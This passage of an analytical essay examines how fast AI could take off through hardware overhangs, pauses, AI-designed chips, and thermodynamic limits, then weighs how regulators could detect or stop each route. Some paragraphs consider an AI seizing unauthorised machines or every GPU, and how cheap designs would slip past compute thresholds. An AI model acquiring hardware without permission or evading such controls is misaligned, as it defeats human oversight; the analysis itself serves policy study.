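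Sandberg and Shulman thought the evidence suggested that software was the obstacle to progress in AI. Computing hardware had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg admitted that better hardware had clearly helped in some fields, such as chess and computer vision.

The argument doesn't quite fit neural networks, because it leaves out the computation needed for training. Even if hardware is the obstacle, and a company has to use every chip it owns to train the first human-level AI, it can run many copies on the same chips once training ends. An early AI could therefore also arrive with an overhang.

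An overhang has a sudden effect only if the software also improves suddenly. If AI went from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a person in one upgrade, its owners might move it onto every available machine within weeks. If it got there through many 1% improvements, companies would already be using their chips to run slightly weaker versions, and each improvement would make those copies a little better without adding many more.

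### Whether AI was in an overhang in 2020

Ten years later, the researcher Andy Jones suggested in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that an overhang already existed. OpenAI had just released GPT-3. By the estimates Jones used, it cost about $5 million in computation and perhaps $10 million in staff, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. One of them could easily spend a billion dollars on a model that used a hundred times GPT-3's computation. Jones feared that GPT-3 would lead to such projects within months.

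Jones was describing an overhang of money, since not all the chips existed yet. He calculated that the chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of the quarterly data-centre sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. A project a hundred times as large would have taken a whole quarter's sales, so several companies could not have done it at once. He listed other possible obstacles, such as connecting half a million chips and designing networks that could read longer texts.

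Nine months later he called his post "shrill" and said that reality had fallen far short of his fears. He still thought that much larger projects were affordable, but their backers had been harder to persuade than he expected. Gwern had given a reason for this in the discussion. He thought DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece from brain-inspired designs, while OpenAI was betting that simple networks would keep improving as they got larger.

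GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 64 times as much computation to train as GPT-3. Jones was therefore roughly right about how much room there was for growth, but the growth took nearly three years. His case shows that an overhang can persist as long as the people who could use it doubt that using it will work, and that it can take years to use up even after they are convinced.

### Where more machines could come from

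Since then, the largest developers have been spending heavily on new data centres, so they probably have few suitable chips standing idle. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI had to build Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, before it could train Grok 3. That took 122 days, but one or two years is more typical for such a cluster, and Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four or five years. Companies would hardly wait that long if they could rent the same capacity elsewhere. But this evidence is indirect, and a chip can be busy without doing much arithmetic, as in the memory example.

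Under the definition in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, an overhang exists if owners can divert a large amount of hardware to a powerful AI once the software exists, even if no chips are idle beforehand. If the chips in Colossus resemble those in the memory example, Colossus could run about 250,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model, nearly 35 times as many as the cluster that trained the model. But a company that owned Colossus would probably use it to train a larger model in the first place, so it would gain less from moving the model to other machines.

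The quickest way for a company to get more machines for research is to divert those that serve its customers. In a scenario from the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory devotes 50% of its computing power to making its models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Moving the customers' share to capability research would give that research 1.9 times as much computing power. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, so the research would speed up by only about 38%.

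Buying or renting other companies' machines could bring a larger gain, but those companies would have to give up their own AI work. A laboratory that already had a tenth of the world's AI chips could get at most ten times as many without new production, and it would presumably have to pay very high prices long before reaching that limit. A laboratory with a thousandth of the chips could in principle get a thousand times as many, so this route could make the most difference to a small project that unexpectedly made a breakthrough.

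An AI, or people using one, might also take over machines without permission. In 2003 a computer worm infected at least 75,000 machines within half an hour, but ordinary computers are poor substitutes for a cluster. A 200-gigabyte model is too large for most of them, and splitting it among many would mean sending intermediate results over the internet for every token. Using a large data centre without permission would be much more useful, though the owner would be more likely to notice.

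### Whether a pause would build an overhang

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they think it would create an overhang. If a government banned large training runs for several years while chips kept improving, companies could train far larger models as soon as the ban ended. Safety researchers would have less time with each new level of AI than if progress had been steady. In an extreme case, the ban might last until a dangerous model could run on a home computer, and no government could then control it.

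Gan's model can put numbers on the argument. It covers a takeoff from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, which takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Quadrupling research computation doubles the speed of research, so the laboratory's capacity for research doubles every year. The takeoff requires a fixed total of this capacity, after allowing for the help that better AI gives. If a laboratory pauses for p months at the start, the takeoff afterwards lasts T months, where

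2^(p/12) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^1.5 − 1

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the pause | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 23 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 30.5 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 61 months |

A two-year pause would thus delay the end of the takeoff by about a year, but it would cut the time people have to study AI as it gets steadily stronger from 18 months to six and a half. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much researchers can learn during the pause from an AI that isn't improving. People who think most safety work needs AI close to the dangerous level have more reason to worry about an overhang.

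In a discussion of *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a commenter estimated a much larger effect. He supposed that a three-year pause would cover three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, for a 64-fold gain. Another 64-fold gain from algorithms and an eightfold increase in spending would then allow a training run about 32,000 times as large. But he based the fourfold figure on two Nvidia chips released about two years apart. At that rate, hardware would improve only eightfold in three years, and with his other figures unchanged, the training run would be about 4,000 times as large.

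The best reply to these calculations, which the essay itself makes, is that a pause would also slow the growth of computing power. Chipmakers would invest less if their largest customers stopped training bigger models. Investors would put less money into AI research, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would also have to do some of the postponed work in sequence afterwards, however many chips they had. The essay therefore argues that developers probably could not use up a large overhang within a few months. In Gan's model, if computing power doubled only once a year during a two-year pause, the takeoff afterwards would last 11 months instead of six and a half.

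History also gives little reason to expect a rapid catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example of a technology that caught up with its old trend after something external stopped its progress. The closest was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very rapidly for two years without quite reaching the earlier trend.

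AI Impacts suggests that temporary bans often become permanent or give way to other restrictions, and that investors and skilled workers leave a field when they stop expecting it to grow. These would be reasons to expect slower progress after a pause, but they may not apply to a pause that covers only the largest training runs, because companies would still want chips to run existing models for their customers. Jet engines kept improving without demand from fast cars because those cars were a negligible part of the market. If running existing models created most of the demand for AI chips, a ban on training would similarly have little effect on chipmakers.

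The size of the overhang therefore depends heavily on what the pause covers. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year pause between the United States and China. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would also use tradable permits for computing power to keep growth to one doubling a year. If computing power itself doubled every year, there would still be 32 times as much after five years.

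A growing stock of chips can also make an agreement to pause harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country that is six months behind the leader when both agree to stop. The country would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly continued from the first day, but only 5.74 months if it waited two years before cheating, because it would have much more computing power and the leader would be no further ahead. These figures come from an invented scenario, but the catch-up time would shrink in any model where computing power grows during the pause and makes research faster.

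### When more thinking becomes better thinking

More copies can produce better answers if someone can recognise a good one. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem. If their attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 copies succeeds, and with 1,000 copies a success is almost certain. If the problem is to prove a theorem, a proof checker can then pick out the correct proof. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't fully independent. More copies also don't help if the model has no chance of having the necessary idea.

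Copies are also of limited use when each step depends on the one before. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. A project with 100 such steps would go no faster with 580,000 copies than with one, unless the steps themselves could be divided. Faster thinking, however, would shorten every step that consists of thought.

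This is the basis of an argument that AI could take off without first becoming more intelligent than people. A language model that reached human level and ran on specialised chips might do theoretical research tens to hundreds of times as fast as a person. It would also have read far more than any human researcher. In a year, without being redesigned, it might do decades of work on AI theory and chip design, and use the results to train a much better AI.

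The argument depends on how much of the research time is spent thinking. Suppose a project takes a person 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes the thinking in less than a day but still waits 10 days, so the whole project goes only about nine times as fast. For that AI to do 20 years of research in one year, thinking would have to take up about 96% of the original time. Some mathematics and algorithm design may qualify, but most present AI research probably doesn't, because it needs experiments that have to share a limited supply of chips. A proponent of a fast takeoff answered a similar objection by saying that AI progress would only have to become ten times as fast to count as an intelligence explosion.

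Speed improves the quality of results when the AI can make good use of extra time. A chess program that searches ten times as fast can look further ahead before each move, so it plays better. A mathematician with a year to think can solve problems she couldn't solve in a day, partly because she can develop new methods along the way. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times as fast would probably still not invent calculus. Human-level AI would presumably be more like the mathematician, but only if it could keep learning from its own work over the equivalent of many years.

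## Better chips and more chips

Once a company has no more machines to spread a model over, it needs better chips or more of them, and AI could help with both. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two hardware loops that could operate alongside the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more or better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories.

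### What goes into each loop

The chip technology loop depends on the research and design work that engineers now do at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print the circuits). Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates the returns parameter r for this work, counting doublings of chip technology instead of software efficiency. Recent history suggests an r of about 5 for all the inputs together. If human thought makes up 60% of those inputs, doubling human thought alone gives an r of 3.

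Forethought then roughly doubles that figure, because better chips also let companies train more capable models. It lowers the result to about 4 because the easiest improvements run out, and again because experts warn that current chips are approaching their limits. It still expects r to be well above 1, and gives about a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate by itself. Most of these adjustments are judgements, but r would have to be much lower than the historical figure for the loop to die out.

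The chip production loop also needs physical labour, so AI can't run it alone until robots can build and operate factories. If robots did all the work, twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots and factories in the same time. That gives an r of 1, or steady exponential growth. Better robots would raise r above 1, while scarcer raw materials would lower it. Forethought expects innovation to make up for scarcity, as it has in the past, and gives this loop an 80% chance of accelerating.

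Its historical comparison is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. That acceleration has since ended, largely because people chose to have fewer children. Forethought's percentages don't account for human choices, including any decision to slow AI down.

A loop can also accelerate without being fast. Suppose factories take three years to double their output the first time, and r is 1.2. By the formula for the software loop, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so 18 doublings take 24 years. With r = 1, they take 54 years.

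### What AI already does in chip design

To design a chip, engineers choose an architecture, describe its logic in code, and turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires. They send the finished layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. AI has helped with layouts for years. Google used its AlphaChip system to arrange circuit blocks on three generations of its AI chips, but people still designed the chips.

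OpenAI developed the Jalapeño chip with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the companies had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes Jalapeño as probably the strongest example so far of AI's role in a real chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, on three open models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's systems.

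AI explored ways to implement the chip's architecture, sped up testing and improved the arithmetic circuits, but OpenAI has not said that AI invented the architecture. According to Tom's Hardware, the AI-assisted designs were 56% better than human ones for one multiplier, but only 10% better for a circuit that keeps running totals. The larger units that do most of the calculation shrank by 8% to 10%. A 10% reduction makes room for about 11% more of them in the same area, so AI's improvements to the circuits probably explain only a small part of the chip's advantage.

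How much time AI saved is also unclear. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years as the usual time for a new custom chip, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives two to three years for a high-performance one. Depending on the starting point and the comparison, the team was between two and 27 months faster than usual. Broadcom reuses logic from its other chips, which presumably accounts for some of that saving.

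AI needs much less supervision on simple designs. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. The processor scored about as well as an entry-level Intel chip from 2011. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that the developers had tested it only in simulation and used an academic model of a manufacturing process. The task may also have been easier because the agent's underlying models had been trained on similar open designs. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reported that an improved version of the agent had spent about 80 hours designing an accelerator for a method of compressing a language model's working memory.

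Architect Labs, a chip start-up, gave AI more of the work on its Redwood chip. Two people wrote the specification, and the company says AI then produced and checked the logic in less than two weeks. Redwood can run models with over a billion parameters, but as of late September it existed only on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate other designs. The company's claim that Redwood does 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer is therefore based on a projection.

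People still set the direction in other recent projects. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), they chose the goals, proposed features and decided when to stop, while agents wrote and revised the design. The agents ran 115 simulations and prepared 40 versions for an FPGA, but did only four runs on the physical board.

The engineer Siddharth Garg, quoted in NYU Tandon's *DAC 2025* (2025), thinks chip design is harder to automate than programming. Little design data is public, and qualities such as power use and crowded wiring are harder to measure than whether a program works. The three leading design-software companies now offer agents that run their existing tools and use the results to decide what to try next. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) reports that all the advertised speed-up figures come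 from the companies or their customers, often with different baselines. The evidence that AI is useful in chip design is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular speed-up.

### How long one turn takes

A software update can reach every machine in a data centre within hours, but a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips and somebody has installed them.

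| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Designing a new AI chip | One and a half to three years |
| Manufacturing, packaging and testing a batch | About three to six months |
| Building a large data centre | One to two years |
| Building and equipping a chip factory | Three years or more |

Some steps can overlap, such as building a data centre while designing the chips. But the steps after tape-out still limit how much time AI can save by speeding up the design. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI started work on Jalapeño in mid-2024 and reached tape-out in late 2025. It planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026, about 30 months after starting and 14 months after tape-out. If AI had done all the work before tape-out instantly, the project would still have taken 14 months. AI could also shorten some of the later work, such as finding faults and writing software, but the chips would still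 need months in the factory.

New factories take longer. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Robots could work around the clock, but the factories would also need advanced manufacturing equipment, and if demand rose suddenly, the equipment makers would have to expand their own factories first. Existing factories could switch from phone chips to AI chips more quickly, but only up to their total capacity.

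Even after production starts, a better chip improves the stock only gradually. Suppose a year's production equals a third of the AI chips already in use, and a new design is four times as powerful as the old one. After a year, the new chips add 1.33 times the original computing power, so the total is 2.33 times what it was, rather than four times. Factories would have to make far more chips, or owners retire the old ones, before most of the stock reached the new level.

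Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the physics of computation, considers these delays a strong objection to foom. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that new chips take months or years, so they can't cause a takeoff that lasts days. He also considers an AI that takes over every suitable GPU in the world. He put their number at fewer than a million in 2023, enough to perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. If training a human-level AI took that many operations and the next level took ten times as many, the AI would need ten days to train a successor. The stock of chips has grown since, so his figure is out of date, but a larger stock would not remove the wait for new hardware.

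The delays matter less in a takeoff that lasts a year or more. The software loop described earlier, with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, completes five doublings in about ten months, but the next two take another ten. If chips that AI began designing at the start then arrive and quadruple the laboratory's computing power, they add as much as those two software doublings. The hardware could keep progress going as the software loop slows.

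### How far the three explosions could go

The loops can also succeed together when each would fail alone. If S is the efficiency of the software, H is the quality of the chips and E is cumulative research effort, then

S × H ∝ E^(r_S) × E^(r_H) = E^(r_S + r_H)

A software loop with r = 0.7 and a chip loop with r = 0.8 would each die out alone, but together they have an r of 1.5. The calculation assumes that new designs take effect immediately, so the actual lags could delay the acceleration even if they did not prevent it.

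Davidson and his co-authors combine the loops into three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion uses existing chips. An AI-technology explosion adds better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion also adds more factories. The table below gives Forethought's estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate once AI did all the work. The last column shows how much effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits.

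| Explosion | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | 13 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | About 75% | 19 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | About 90% | 24 with energy captured on Earth, 33 with all the sun's energy |

If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 82.5%. The estimate of 75% is lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, extra intelligence might not help much with research if physical experiments were the main obstacle.

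The figure of 13 orders of magnitude for software starts from the estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote, would need 10²⁹ operations to train. If its operations were as useful as the brain's, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce training compute by five orders of magnitude. They add four to twelve more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution probably did not find the best algorithms. The total is 9 to 17, with 13 in the middle. This is the least certain of their limits because GPT-6's training compute and the possible improvement beyond the brain are both guesses.

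The potential growth in chip production can be estimated from the energy available. By their estimate, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so raising that share to 10–30% would allow a hundredfold increase. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these gains would be 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output in space would add about nine more orders of magnitude. Even the growth on Earth would require 18 doublings, the same number as in the earlier factory example, and an immense amount of construction.

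Chip technology accounts for the remaining six orders of magnitude, but conventional chips could provide only about two. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, modelled the energy a chip uses to switch transistors and send signals through wires. They estimated that conventional silicon chips could become 50 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, with a median of about 200. If each generation did 1.7 times as much work per joule as the last, ten generations would use up a 200-fold gain.

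Energy efficiency does not set a fixed limit on the size of an AI project, because a company can use more electricity. Ho and colleagues note that energy is only a small part of the cost of computation. At their median efficiency, conventional chips using as much energy as the whole world used in 2021 could perform about 10³⁵ operations in a year, billions of times as many as it took to train GPT-4.

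### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

The other four orders of magnitude depend on approaching Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one. Thermodynamics does not allow the lost information to vanish without an effect elsewhere, so the computer must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.018 electronvolts (eV). One joule could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

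An ordinary arithmetic operation erases bits because it takes in more information than it keeps. For example, combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result and discarding the originals loses eight bits. Davidson and his co-authors allow ten erasures per operation to cover intermediate steps, so one joule could power about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. They estimate that current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. A cluster performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would use 100 kilowatts at today's efficiency and a thirtieth of a watt at the limit.

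On Earth, cooling the chip would not get around the limit. Erasing a bit at a lower temperature releases less heat, but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump that heat into a room-temperature environment.

### Whether the brain is already near the limit

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Every signal moves thousands of ions across nerve cell membranes, and the cells must then pump them back. He took this as evidence that people could build a much more efficient mind.

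Cannell replied that the brain is close to the best that practical hardware can do. If the brain were a million times less efficient than possible, chips could still improve a millionfold after AI matched its efficiency. That might take two decades at past rates, but an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. If the brain is near the limit, however, most of the possible improvement will have already happened by the time AI is as efficient as a person. Cannell concluded in *Brain Efficiency* that this would make the takeoff slower.

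He first argued that the simple Landauer value applies to a switch that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time. By his calculation, a conventional switch needs about 0.1 eV to keep its error rate near 1%, and about 1 eV to be highly reliable. Every nanometre of ordinary wire also loses about as much energy per bit as a switch. He estimated that the brain's wiring needs up to about a watt and its synapses, the connections between neurons, need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain uses about 10 watts, so it would be within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

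Both sides can cite physics using the same figures. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each operation uses about 600,000 eV. A millionfold improvement would reduce this to 0.6 eV, which is well above the Landauer limit for ten erasures, about 0.18 eV, but below the energy Cannell thinks a single reliable switch requires.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from 2023, argues that no law of physics requires any of the extra energy. A machine can recover part of the energy that represents a bit when it erases the bit, so high reliability need not raise the minimum. It can use digital circuits in place of the brain's noisy analogue signals, and an 8-bit digital multiplication has a minimum below 0.32 eV. Moving a bit need not use energy either, since a hard drive could drift through empty space with its data.

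Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and accepted that he should have said so more often. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* sided with him and argued that the reply to Cannell relied on exotic machines that might never be practical. But Yudkowsky's larger argument can still succeed if an advanced AI can invent such machines, even if no engineer can build one today.

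Physicists have also disagreed about how energy-efficient the brain is. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records the opposing presumption that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use because the brain uses so much energy. Both could be right if the brain is nearly as efficient as a brain made of living cells can be, but still far from Landauer's limit, which applies to all machines.

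The most damaging reply to Cannell, from a commenter in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, accepts his numbers but points out that an AI could use a brain the size of a factory. A 100-megawatt data centre could power ten million machines that used as little energy as a brain, or about 330,000 that used 30 times as much. Another commenter recalled a comparison with birds, which may use less energy per mile than jets but can't carry hundreds of passengers. Cannell answered that chipmakers can't quickly increase production by several orders of magnitude. That is a reasonable objection to a takeoff that needs a great deal of new hardware within weeks, but it rests on limits on manufacturing rather than on thermodynamics.

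Cannell's estimates for ordinary chips are close to those of Ho and his co-authors. He thought the GPUs of 2021 were only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. A hundredfold gain would still let a company run a hundred times as many copies of an AI on the same electricity.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information, so a computer that never lost any could in principle use less energy than the limit. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate preserves enough information to recover the inputs. A computer built from such gates can run a calculation, copy the answer and then run the steps backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

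Avoiding erasure saves energy only if the circuits also change state gradually and recover the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. Such computers tend to be slower, larger and more sensitive to noise, and Cannell adds that engineers have not worked out how to keep the circuits synchronised. In 2020, according to the conversation with Wolpert, statistical physicists generally considered the approach a non-starter. In 2023 Cannell described the field as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students.

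The field has since attracted some commercial interest. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing, which Frank had joined, demonstrated a test chip that recovered part of the energy in simple circuits. Such a chip is far from a processor that could run a large language model, and the main AI chips of 2026, including Jalapeño, use conventional irreversible logic.

*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that reversible computers would be most useful in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove, and much less useful on Earth. An AI might solve the engineering problems faster than people have, but it would still have to manufacture the computers before it could run on them.

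## What each route means for human control

A government that wanted to slow the hardware routes could start with the few companies that make advanced chips and with large data centres, which are hard to hide. It would have much more trouble finding a researcher with a new learning algorithm and a few chips. The table compares the five routes on how much time people would have and what they could do with it. Nobody has seen any of these takeoffs, so most entries are inferences from how each route works.

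| Route | Warning | Who could do it | What outsiders could measure | Where people could stop it | Would old safeguards carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler design | None to two years, by Byrnes's estimate | Tens of thousands of groups, once the design is known | Published research and little else | Before the design spreads | Least likely |
| One discovery | Perhaps months, mostly inside one laboratory | Anyone might find it, but large laboratories would gain most | A jump in test scores, after training | Before the first large training run | Depends on how much the design changes |
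| Software loop | Months or more, if companies share their data | A few large laboratories | How much research AI does, and how fast models improve | At each training run, or by halting the AI researchers | Only if they pass new tests each time |
| Existing hardware | Months of training, then days | Owners of large clusters | Chips, electricity and rented machines | At the data centre | Mostly, but there is far more to watch |
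| Better and more chips | Months to years | A few companies and countries | Orders, factories and power stations | At chip factories and their suppliers | Mostly, until someone trains a new model |

### How much warning there would be

New chips give the longest warning, since someone has to order equipment and build factories. A move onto existing chips could happen within days, but outsiders could estimate its size in advance. An inspector who knew how much text a laboratory was training on, and for how long, could use the earlier formula to calculate the maximum number of tokens per second the cluster could later produce, even without knowing the model's size.

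Signs of a software loop would appear first in a company's own records, and outsiders have begun to see more of these records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to saved versions of its models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. But the four will see inside only one company, and an evaluation of safeguards may not show how fast research is speeding up.

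A single discovery would give outsiders less evidence to work from. A company might see from a few experiments of different sizes that a new method improves relative to the old one as training runs get larger. Outsiders would probably learn of it only when the company published the finished model's scores. People inside the company would have the time between those experiments and the end of the large training run to respond, usually a matter of months.

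In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that developers of a new, simpler design will probably not put it to work at all before it becomes superintelligent. They would need so little computing power that revenue would not be urgent, and an engineer who could prepare the current version for customers would achieve more by improving it. Outsiders would then see no product, no sales and no large order for chips. If Greenblatt is right that expensive, inefficient versions will come first, the same design would appear on a large cluster more than a year earlier, and an auditor in that data centre might notice it.

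### What limits on chips can reach

Some laws already cover models based on the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to TensorFeed, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic has proposed a similar test for federal law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

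Limits on chips work best against the hardware routes because they directly restrict the amount of hardware. A company that can't get more machines can't spread its model over them, and a country without advanced chip factories can't quickly build up its own stock of chips. But the limits have to cover running models as well as training them. A rule that covers only training wouldn't stop a company from starting thousands of copies the day after it finishes an approved training run, and it may also build up an overhang.

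The software loop is harder to restrain by limiting chips. Suppose a government halved the number of chips a laboratory could use. The laboratory would have half as many AI researchers and half as much computing power for their experiments, so research would go about half as fast. In the basic model, a loop with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one month makes three years of progress in 7.5 months. With half the chips, it takes 15 months. The delay is useful, but r stays the same, so progress still accelerates. Freezing the number of chips would not slow the loop at all in this model, which already assumes a fixed stock.

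A government might instead restrict only the chips that run experiments. The effect would depend on how easily research labour can replace computing power. In the production function used earlier, if a laboratory's research labour had already grown a thousandfold, halving its computing power for experiments would cut its output by half at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but by less than 1% at 2.58. The evidence doesn't settle which figure is closer, so nobody can predict whether such a rule would stop the loop or barely affect it.

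A cheap, simple design would almost entirely escape controls based on computing power. Byrnes guesses that training would take about 2 × 10²² operations, which is 1/5,000 of California's threshold. If lawmakers lowered the threshold that far, the law would cover any training run that cost about $13,000 or more at the rate used earlier, including those of many university groups and start-ups. The machines could also be much harder for inspectors to find. Colossus had over 100,000 chips, while Byrnes guesses that a single gaming GPU could be enough.

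Fixed thresholds become weaker even without such a breakthrough. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, roughly the rate that Cunningham and his co-authors assume, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. The requirement would take nearly eight years to fall to 2 × 10²². The largest developers would probably remain above the threshold throughout, because their budgets are growing, but smaller developers could reach today's leading abilities without crossing it. Smaller developers might take longer than these figures suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain from better algorithms appeared only in large training runs.

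Lawmakers could instead define the threshold by a model's abilities, as companies can already do in their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on the computing thresholds in law, but the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not, so OpenAI could apply the Preparedness Framework to a model that has dangerous abilities but was trained with little computing power. A government would find that harder, because it would first have to know that the model existed.

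### Byrnes on regulating a simple design

Once researchers have developed the new design, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks it would probably help slightly if governments knew where the giant data centres are and what code they run. In his view, the important work is happening among researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code online. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this research that he calls discussing the idea a waste of time, even if it were a good one.

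He also worries that campaigns to pause AI may help researchers who want to replace large language models. The campaigns mostly criticise these models, so the researchers can agree with the criticism and present their own work as the safer alternative. He cites some who describe such work as "controllable", "robust" or "interpretable". He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade regulators as well as themselves.

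Byrnes sees one way to slow such a takeoff deliberately. A single group would need to be far ahead, keep its algorithm secret and use its lead for careful testing. He thinks this could gain months at most. The secrecy would also prevent outside researchers from studying the design's risks. Publishing the design would let them study it, but thousands of others could then build it too.

The figure of tens of thousands depends on his estimate of the computing power needed, which has little direct evidence behind it. If the new design needed as much computation as GPT-4, a training run would cost about $13 million at the same rate. Many companies and governments could still afford that, but a graduate student couldn't, and the cluster needed would be easier to detect. The case against regulating chips is therefore strong only if the design is very cheap to train as well as simple.

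### Whether a simpler system would be easier to inspect

A simpler AI could still be hard to check. An engineer could read its few pages of code in an afternoon, but the code would mostly describe how the system learns. What it knew and what it was trying to do would depend heavily on what it had learned, and that could be as hard to read as it is now. The example model has a short training program and 100 billion weights. A person looking at one weight a second would need about 3,200 years to see them all, and would still understand very little.

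Nobody can read a person's plans from their genome, even though its instructions for wiring a brain may be short. Similarly, the kind of system Byrnes has in mind may have a simple design, but people may still be unable to read its plans from that design.

A cheap design could still help with inspection by letting researchers train many versions, changing one thing at a time to see how each change affected the system's behaviour. At $13,000 each, 100 versions would cost $1.3 million. Nobody can afford to do this with the largest language models. But researchers might not have time for it, since the same low cost would let everyone else train the system too.

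Tests of the finished system might also go out of date quickly. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to keep learning while it works, as people do. It might fail a test for a dangerous skill because it hasn't yet learned the subject, then learn it the following week. Test results for a language model with fixed weights stay valid longer, although better tools or instructions can still bring out abilities that the test missed.

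### Which safeguards carry over

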